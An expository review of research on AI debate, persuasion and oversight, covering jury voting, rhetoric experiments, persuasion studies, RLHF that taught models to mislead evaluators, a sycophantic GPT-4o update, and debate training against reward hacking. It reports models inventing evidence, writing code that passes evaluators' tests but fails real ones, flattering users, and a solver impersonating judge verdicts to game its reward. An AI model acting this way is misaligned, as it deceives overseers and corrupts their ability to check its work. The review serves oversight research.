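An advocate can learn to exploit a judge's predictable weaknesses. In a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce this risk.

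The argument resembles an old result about voting. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of seven about 71%. Adding judges doesn't help if they all share the same weakness, because they will be wrong together. If each judge is usually wrong, a majority is wrong even more often. Three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

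After the experiments, Carro and colleagues tested majority voting by forming groups of three from people who had judged the same debate. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 63% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 46% and 65%.

Most of this rise comes from the debate rather than voting. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, individuals were right about 48% of the time before a debate and 59% after it. Voting therefore made the groups about five points less accurate than individuals before the debate and about four points more accurate afterwards, roughly as the theory predicts once judges are right more than half the time.

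Discussion did not clearly improve human judges' accuracy. Groups who talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate were right 63% of the time before talking and 62% after. When a person discussed the question with two AI models, one arguing for each answer, accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could have been chance.

Discussion could spread errors among AI judges. The researchers assembled panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed one or two copies in each to hold the false belief. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, but more gave up a correct answer (26%) than an incorrect one (18%), even though the correct judges had been more confident. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The drop was largest, from 93% to 82%, in panels where most judges had begun with the true belief.

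Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-judge panels drawn from several models, but slightly lowered it in seven-judge panels made up of a single model. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones. These results support using diverse panels, but the mixed panels also had assigned personalities and backgrounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of different models from the effect of different personalities.

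Voudouris and his co-authors worry most about an advocate who searches for the particular claims that fool a jury, and these tests don't include one. The debaters defended fixed statements and knew nothing about the judges. Judges on a panel that does well against them might still share a weakness that an advocate trained against the panel would find.

### Letting the advocates settle the dispute

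Another proposal reduces what the judge has to decide by asking the advocates to resolve their own disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from human mediation. Two AI models begin with different answers. In each round, they identify the crux, the specific premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then considers the other's evidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker model gives the final verdict.

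On difficult, expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with standard debate. Jiang and colleagues study cases in which one of two answers is correct, so judges did about as well with standard debate as they would have by guessing at random.

The method can end in three ways: both models settle on the true answer, both settle on a false one, or they still disagree. A weak judge will nearly always accept an answer on which both models agree. Her accuracy is therefore roughly

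P(agree on the truth) + P(still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that she picks the right side of an unresolved dispute. Suppose the models agree on the truth in 40% of cases, agree on a false answer in 15% and remain divided in 45%. A judge who can only guess between them will be right 62.5% of the time. In a debate, where neither side may concede, she would be right only half the time.

The judge's accuracy improved in this example only because the models corrected each other. Jiang and colleagues prove that a judge's ability matters little when the models usually reach agreement. They also prove that their method beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is a reasonable guide to whether they are right.

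This method relies less on the judge to detect dishonesty and more on the advocates to be honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they say that both their method and debate are vulnerable to a model that is fundamentally dishonest. Their method may be more vulnerable than debate, because a dishonest model could refuse to concede while an honest one keeps an open mind. If the honest model gave way, neither model would tell the judge what was wrong with the answer.

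## Experiments that vary the rhetoric or the honesty of the argument

When a judge in a debate experiment picks the false answer, it is hard to tell whether the dishonest debater had better evidence, a more confident style, a weaker opponent or some other advantage. Reading the transcripts afterwards, as Michael and colleagues did, can miss the effect of a confident tone. A more direct method is to write two versions of an argument that differ in only one feature, give each person one version at random, and compare the verdicts. Any gap too large to be chance must then come from that feature. Researchers have used this method to vary an argument's style and whether the person or AI model making it is trying to inform or mislead.

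### Rewriting one side of a debate

In a study from October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested style using four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. One AI debater accused the culprit, a guest named Fiona Duncan, and the other accused an innocent guest, Colonel Barrow. Judges read only the debate, in which each side described the facts, made its accusation and then rebutted the other side's.

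Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, making 68 debates in total. In each altered debate, the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to use anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length, and left the opponent's words unchanged. They altered the true side as often as the false one, so they could tell whether judges were responding to the technique or to which side was true.

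Each participant judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. The table shows how much each technique moved the verdicts of the remaining 369 towards the side that used it.

| Technique | What the altered side did | Shift in percentage points | 95% interval |
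|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one point as the standard for judging the rest | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Connected the same facts with faulty reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Put the same facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | Added a second reason, with its own facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

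The combined shift was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the shift for each individual technique was not. Each technique had only 72 to 76 judges, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The estimates are too close together to show which technique works best.

Liu and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the true side used a technique and about 43% when the false side did, a gap about twice the 8.6-point shift. An advocate for the false side who can choose how to argue, facing an opponent who argues plainly, could therefore lower a judge's accuracy from above 50% to below it.

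### Whether the rhetoric caused the shift

Before using an altered debate, the researchers showed it to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. If a draft failed, they generated another. The 8.6 points are therefore closer to what an advocate could gain by testing drafts on AI judges first than to the typical effect of jargon or a fallacy. Khan and colleagues similarly selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

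The screening also makes it less certain that the rhetoric itself moved the judges. Rewriting an argument changes many small things, and some rewrites will be more convincing for reasons unrelated to the technique. The researchers kept only drafts that moved an AI judge, so they may have selected for these other improvements too. They could have checked by rewriting one side in plain language, screening those drafts in the same way, and measuring how far they moved people. The study shows that selected rewrites can move judges, but without this comparison it can't show how much of the movement came from the rhetoric.

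Two of the techniques, length and anchoring, also changed what the altered side argued. The longer version added a second reason and more facts, so a judge who found it more convincing may have been responding sensibly to more evidence. An experiment on length alone would repeat or pad the same reason. Anchoring added no new evidence, but the altered side repeated its chosen point in the rebuttal, so judges also heard that point more often. Fallacies and jargon are better tests of rhetoric alone because the researchers kept the plan of facts and conclusions the same. The estimated effects of these two techniques were a little smaller, at about seven points each.

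Keeping the opponent's words fixed ensures that any difference comes from the altered side, but it also means that the opponent never responds to the technique. Liu and colleagues write that rhetoric can influence judgments even when an opposing side can respond. The opponents in their study rebutted the accusation, but they did not rebut the fallacy or translate the jargon, so the study doesn't show whether debate would correct these effects if it worked as its designers intend.

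In the plain debates, 71% of judges chose the side that spoke first. The figure was 67% when that side used a technique and 50% when the second side used one. Compared with plain debates, the techniques seem to have helped only the second speaker. The estimate of 8.6 points is half the difference between 67% and 50%, so it averages the techniques' effects for the first and second speakers.

The imbalance may be chance, since only 72 people judged the plain debates. A rough test of whether the techniques helped both speakers equally gives p = 0.06. Another plausible explanation is that the second speaker gives the final rebuttal, so a technique used there is the last thing the judge reads before deciding.

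Judges also did badly in the plain debates, where they were right only about 51% of the time. Human judges did much better in the hidden-story debates, where a single quotation could show that a claim was false. Liu and colleagues show that rhetoric can sway people who are close to guessing, but the effect might be smaller in a similar test with decisive evidence.

### The apparent advantage of speaking first

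Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of order, but the two orders were tested on different stories. The true side always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and the necklace, and always second in those about a missing briefcase and a stolen trophy.

Among the judges who explained their decisions, accuracy varied by story: 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. If order made no difference, the two stories in which the true side spoke first would still have a one in six chance of being the two with the highest accuracy. The p-value of less than 0.001 does not account for this, because it treats the 369 judgments as independent when there were only four stories.

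Other evidence suggests that the stories do not fully explain the difference. Visitors to the website that published the mysteries had voted on who was guilty after reading the full text. In each pair of stories, the culprit received far more votes than the innocent rival in one story and only slightly more in the other, so neither pair was clearly harder. The six AI models also judged the plain debates, and they did better when the true side spoke second (8 of 12 verdicts right) than when it spoke first (5 of 12). It is therefore plausible that order affects people. To test this, researchers would have to show each debate to some people in one order and to others in the reverse order.

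### Whether judges noticed the techniques

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased arguing. 55% said they had in altered debates, compared with 49% in unaltered ones. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate correctly named the altered side, and 11% named both the side and the technique.

Judges who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it less often than other judges (48% against 63%). Recognising the technique may have made them discount the argument. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid prompting judges to look for it, so rejecting a side may instead have made judges more inclined to call it biased.

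Recognising the altered side did not make judges more accurate. Judges who recognised it were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. This is expected when true and false sides use the same techniques equally often, because a judge who marks down the side with the jargon will reject as many true answers as false ones. Familiarity with the technique did not help either, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

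The kind of evidence judges relied on may matter more. Those who based their decision mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help. However, most of the difference comes from the necklace story, where the culprit's heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. Judges who relied on physical evidence in that story were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. Many of the others thought the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his large pockets. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. The advice would therefore help when the decisive clue is physical, but a judge cannot know in advance whether it is.

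### Persuaders paid to inform or to mislead

In the Brown study, both the true and the false side tried to win. Another design assigns the same persuader to help on some questions and mislead on others. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used this design in a quiz. Each question had two possible answers, and 888 people earned money for answering correctly. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024.

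For each of the ten questions, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the quiz taker towards the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The table shows how often quiz takers answered correctly.

| Partner | When the partner argued for the right answer | When the partner argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
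|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, both when arguing for correct answers and when arguing for wrong ones. Its advantage was larger when it was misleading people, who followed it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. The average over all questions resembles a consultancy result, because the partner was honest on about half of them. Talking to either kind of partner didn't improve people's accuracy overall, since the misleading advice lowered it about as much as the honest advice raised it.

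People working alone were wrong 30% of the time. When Claude tried to mislead them, they were wrong 45% of the time, so its lies account for about 15 of those 45 percentage points. A deception rate alone therefore overstates the effect of the deception, because some judges would have chosen the false answer anyway. This was less of a problem in most of the debate experiments described earlier, because judges in them usually started near 50%.

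The results also bear on whether truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. Relative to the number of answers each could change, honest arguments had about twice the effect of lies. Claude's lies lowered accuracy by 15 points and its honest arguments raised it by 12, but 70% of unaided answers were right and could be spoiled, while only 30% were wrong and could be corrected. Claude's honest arguments corrected, on balance, 41% of the answers that would have been wrong, and its lies spoiled 22% of those that would have been right. For human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%. The difference may partly reflect people being less sure of their wrong answers and so easier to move.

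*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from debates on subjective questions. These questions have no correct answer, so a "lie" in this study means that the model argues against its own belief.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues report that people followed Claude's honest advice 89% of the time but were right only 82% of the time. When there are only two answers, following an honest persuader should be the same as being right, so these figures need some caution. A discrepancy of this size is too small to account for the main pattern, but it could account for a difference of three or four points.

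A follow-up used DeepSeek v3, another AI model, and replaced some of the questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. Honest advice raised accuracy from 75% to 84%, and deceptive advice lowered it to 58%. Overall, DeepSeek was not significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders from the first experiment, though it was more persuasive when misleading people. This comparison is weaker because it is between two separate experiments.

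### How quiz takers learned to resist

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question of the quiz and shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline occurred mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People followed human persuaders about equally often throughout the quiz.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues think that quiz takers learned to distrust the AI after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. They looked at people who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. People followed Claude 73% of the time before such an experience and 61% afterwards. With human persuaders, the same experience made almost no difference. This analysis was exploratory. Some of the difference may reflect who caught the lies, because knowledgeable people are both more likely to catch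 a lie and less likely to follow advice.

If people learn in this way, the order of questions matters. A quiz taker who already knows some answers can use them to test her partner before relying on him for the rest. Most non-expert judges have fewer chances to do this. Participants in the Brown study judged only one debate, so they could not learn from experience which side to distrust.

The researchers also found that Claude wrote about 70 words in an average chat, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and used more words such as "completely" and "totally". Persuaders who used these words more often were more successful. Of five features the researchers analysed together, only the use of these words helped to explain Claude's advantage statistically. But the researchers did not vary the wording at random. A persuader may write "totally" because he has a strong argument, and the count does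 not show how he used the word. To find out whether confident wording persuades people, researchers would have to change the wording and keep the argument the same, as in the Brown study.

### Deceptive labels and deceptive explanations

A persuader can also mislead by stating a verdict without an argument. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of a verdict from the effect of the argument for it. They had 1,192 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then see an AI system's assessment and revise their ratings. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false". Others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the assessments were deliberately wrong, and participants learned this only at the end.

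Deceptive labels raised ratings of false news headlines by 0.71 points, and deceptive explanations raised them by another 0.32. For true headlines, the labels lowered ratings by 1.72 points and the explanations lowered them by another 0.72. In both cases, about 70% of the total change came from the label alone, so people were mostly deferring to the source rather than responding to the argument.

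The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. Danry and colleagues base this on an unplanned comparison, in which deceptive explanations moved people's ratings further. But if people start out closer to the truth, deception can look more persuasive simply because it has more room on the scale. Someone who doubts a false headline and rates it 2, for example, can move down only one point after an honest explanation but up three after a deceptive one.

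Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines less when their conclusion did not follow from the reasons given (a difference of 0.35 points, p = 0.02). For true headlines there was no clear difference. In the Brown study, by contrast, fallacies seemed to help the side that used them, though not significantly. The two results are compatible, because a fallacy can weaken an argument on average and still help in drafts that researchers selected because they swayed an AI judge. The explanations also concerned different headlines, some of which may have been easier to believe for reasons other than logic.

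The study also shows how much the results depend on correct ground truth. One of the paper's example trivia items is "The black box in a plane is black", which it lists as true. The explanation it labels deceptive says the box is bright orange, which is correct. The mistake may affect only the example, but if the analysis used the same answer key, people who accepted the correct explanation would have been counted as deceived.

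### When a change of belief changes the verdict

Whether a rise of one point on a five-point scale changes a judge's verdict depends on where she starts. Suppose 100 judges accept any headline they rate above 3, and each judge's rating of a headline rises by one point. If they all start at 2.5, they all switch from rejecting the headline to accepting it, but if they all start at 1.5, they all still reject it. The average change in belief is the same in both cases.

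An average also may not show how many judges moved. A one-point rise could mean that every judge moved by one point, or that a quarter of them moved by four points and were completely persuaded while the rest did not move. To find the deception rate, researchers need each judge's starting and final ratings, or must ask for a verdict directly, as in the quiz.

A change in a judge's belief can matter even when her verdict stays the same. A judge whose rating moves from 1.5 to 2.5 is easier to persuade next time, and if a developer trains a model on her ratings, the change affects the training too. But the change is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who was too sure of a true answer may become better calibrated after hearing a good argument for the false one.

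### Persuasion and factual accuracy in politics

Many political questions have no correct verdict, but researchers can still check whether the claims that persuade people are accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. An AI model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

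A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 for a model told to focus on facts and evidence. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences in a sympathetic conversation, worked less well than the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. In these conversations, the volume of information mattered more than psychological technique or appeals to what the person already believed.

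Instructions that produced more checkable claims also tended to produce more persuasion, about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Similarly, in the Brown study, adding a second reason had the largest estimated effect of any technique. Judges' apparent weakness for long answers may partly be a reasonable response to more evidence, provided the evidence is sound.

The argument was often less sound. Overall, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims in an average conversation, up from fewer than ten. A typical participant would therefore have received about 16 accurate claims and ten inaccurate ones, instead of at most eight and two, and had little chance to check them in a conversation of about nine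 minutes.

The researchers found the same pattern when they selected replies for persuasiveness. They trained a model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Khan and colleagues found that a similar method made judges more accurate in debates, but their advocates had opponents, and their judges could see which quotations were genuine.

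The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and selection moved people by an estimated 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

### Whether falsehoods do the persuading

In these figures, persuasion and inaccuracy could both result from making more claims, because a model asked for many facts may run out of ones it can state accurately and start making mistakes. The figures therefore do not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use invented information. Its claims became less accurate, but it did not become more persuasive. Across all the conditions, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

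The test with invented information was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, a change that small might have had no visible effect. The evidence still fits the simple explanation that people cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. If so, both kinds persuade them about equally, and a persuader can be careless about accuracy without becoming less persuasive.

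Whether making a model more persuasive also makes it less accurate depends on how the developer does it. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training a model to imitate earlier successful conversations made its claims more accurate and left its persuasiveness about the same.

Checking each claim also misses selective evidence, since a model that made only accurate claims for one side would score 100%. A false claim doesn't prove that the listener reached a bad conclusion either, since the position may have had good arguments that the model did not use. The experiments measure whether the claims people heard were accurate, but not whether their resulting beliefs were. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the first experiment retained between 36% and 42% of the original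 persuasive effect.

### Limiting how much a persuader can say

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. If AI models persuade people mainly by saying more, limiting how much they say should reduce their advantage.

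Experts matched the AI only after coaching, and only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The researchers conclude that its advantage came from supplying more information quickly. The tie alone can't separate the effect of these limits from that of the coaching, but it fits the results of Hackenburg and colleagues and the difference between 70 words and 14 in the quiz.

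The donations are evidence that AI persuasion can change what people do as well as their answers on a rating scale. But there is no correct amount to give, so the donations cannot show whether anyone was misled. Limits on length are a partial safeguard. They stop an advocate from winning by making more claims than the judge or an opponent can examine, but they restrict honest and dishonest advocates equally.

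## Experiments that train AI systems to win a judge's approval

For most of the AI advocates described so far, researchers told a model to persuade, or picked its most persuasive drafts, and then recorded the judge's verdicts, but the model did not learn from them. Training is a harder test of the judge because the verdicts change the model. Rewarding approval many thousands of times amounts to a search for whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

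Suppose a model can only guess at some hard questions, and the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers. One wrong answer in 1,000 has a feature, perhaps a certain tone, that raises its chance of acceptance to 80%. A researcher who prompts the model and reads 100 wrong answers will probably see none with this feature, and about 98% of batches of 16 drafts won't contain one. Now suppose each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. Wrong answers with the feature double relative to the others each round, so after ten rounds they make up about half of all wrong answers. The judge now accepts about 60% of the wrong answers, although the model knows no more than before and nobody meant it to deceive. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also tend to make the kinds of answers the judge accepts more often more common.

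AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and exploiting a judge's weaknesses is one form of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a trick that earns a high score from the reward model may be obvious to the people whose judgments the model was trained to predict. For example, a system trained on an automatic score for summaries learned to write barely readable ones. An experiment therefore has to check whether people also miss the errors that the reward model misses.

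### What people accepted after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this check with two small models. One answered two-choice questions about stories from QuALITY, a dataset used in many debate experiments, and wrote an argument for each answer. The other wrote programs to solve competition problems.

The researchers trained the first model twice, with different reward models. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about these stories, and the other from a public website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The evaluators' later verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with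 whether the programs were actually correct (0.49).

People then judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. Their main limitation was time. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had the full text but only three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language could run their own tests and had ten minutes per program.

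| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, website users' preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on story arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval in all three cases but barely changed how often the models were right. In the second case, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase.

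Evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness does not explain their errors either. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that flaws in the original reward led models to mislead evaluators.

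After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's clearer attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test.

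The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs by analysing the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. In this experiment, the method did little better than guessing, so methods that catch deliberately trained deception may not catch errors that become convincing through training.

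### A model that could not read the story

Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that during training the story model saw only about the first 480 tokens (words and word fragments) of each story, while the stories averaged 5,000. When they asked another AI model whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, it answered no for 86% to 88% of them.

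The reward model's input included none of the story. The model in training could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the choice of model or instructions evidently mattered too.

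Wen's team told critics that the reward model's flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since a hurried rater may judge an argument without opening the source. It is a weaker defence of cutting the text that the model itself could read, because a developer would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. The paper did not mention either restriction.

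The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, and they tested only one of the two reward models for the stories.

They did not repeat the human evaluation either, so nobody knows whether people would have caught the errors that remained after the corrected training. Suppose evaluators had accepted 47% of the wrong answers before that training and 70% afterwards, as in the original study. Because wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen from 24% to 20%. Training can make a model more accurate overall while making its remaining errors more convincing. Wen's results are good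 evidence that people accept such errors when a model has no better way to earn its reward, but they are not good evidence of how often ordinary training produces them.

### A case from a released product

Chandna and colleagues accept that the general danger is real, and say it has already appeared in deployed systems that developers trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. A well-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had started to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

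OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company's automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

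The trial could not have been a strong safeguard, because it measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. The case is weaker evidence about false beliefs, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report how many wrong answers users accepted.

### Training the debaters

Debate is one possible remedy. Irving and colleagues proposed it as a training method, but most later experiments tested it without any training. An early attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate.

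*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training models to debate. In self-play, a small model debated copies of itself on QuALITY questions before an AI judge that could not read the stories. The model wrote alternative speeches for the same side, and training made it more likely to produce speeches that left the judge more confident in that side. This training did not require the correct answers. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, while training lone consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

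The judge was GPT-4-Turbo with further training on human judges' verdicts. Without this training, GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with lone consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants had any training in persuasion. Half of the consultants were defending false answers, so it could have been right at most 78% of the time.

The experiment assigned each debater a side, so it measured whether the judge picked the correct one. A developer would also want to know whether debate teaches a model to give correct answers.

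### A solver with and without a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces human raters with an AI judge. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and several also worked on the 2024 comparison of weak judges and strong debaters.

They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. In the debate version, each problem went as follows:

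1. The solver reasons privately, then writes out a solution and a final answer.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes that accept its answer, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes accept it, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

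The same model played both roles and learned from both. The comparison version had no critic, and the judge saw only the solution.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup resembles a developer using an older model to supervise a newer one. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third version, which rewarded the solver directly for being right and served as an approximate ceiling on performance.

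In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training ends, they keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a determined defence lawyer who attacks the solution as hard as possible. The critic may lie, as long as the solver learns to answer correctly.

### How to see that a judge is being exploited

A judge can err by accepting a wrong solution or by rejecting a correct one. Kenton and colleagues follow both errors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth:

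MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions the judge rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, and FP is the number of wrong solutions the judge accepts. A judge who is always right scores 1, one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct scores 0, and one who is always wrong scores −1.

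The table gives invented figures for 100 solutions, 70 of which are correct in every row.

| Situation | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Approval | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Solver exploits the judge | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 96% | 72% | 0.20 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 15% | 43% | 0.21 |

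In the second row, the solver's solutions are no better than before, but the judge can now barely tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A developer who saw only the approval rate would think the solver had improved greatly. Judge accuracy falls only to 72%, which understates the damage because most of the solutions are correct. The MCC falls sharply whichever player exploits the judge.

A falling MCC, which Kenton and colleagues treat as the mark of reward hacking, can also result from the solver becoming more accurate. If the judge kept accepting 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones while the solver's accuracy rose from 70% to 95%, the MCC would drop from 0.61 to 0.39. A rise from 65% to 75%, which is closer to the range in this experiment, would lower it only from 0.62 to 0.60. The MCC may also fall because the errors that remain as a solver improves are harder to spot.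 Approval that keeps rising while accuracy falls is a surer sign of reward hacking.

### What the critic changed

The lone solver showed that pattern. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC declined, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to add remarks made to look like the judge's verdict or a critic's comments. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

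With a critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak. The solver did not learn the same impersonation behaviour, though it still skipped steps and sometimes labelled a problem as flawed.

At their best, solvers got 74.74% of new problems right with debate training and 72.63% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.30%. Performance gap recovered, the measure that Khan and colleagues applied to judges, here describes the solver. The floor is the lone solver's peak, and the ceiling is the peak after training on correct answers:

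(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, but the gap is small and the percentage is imprecise. The paper's margins of error for the three peaks allow anything from roughly 15% to 75%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The ceiling also comes from a single training run, while the lone solver had three and debate had four.

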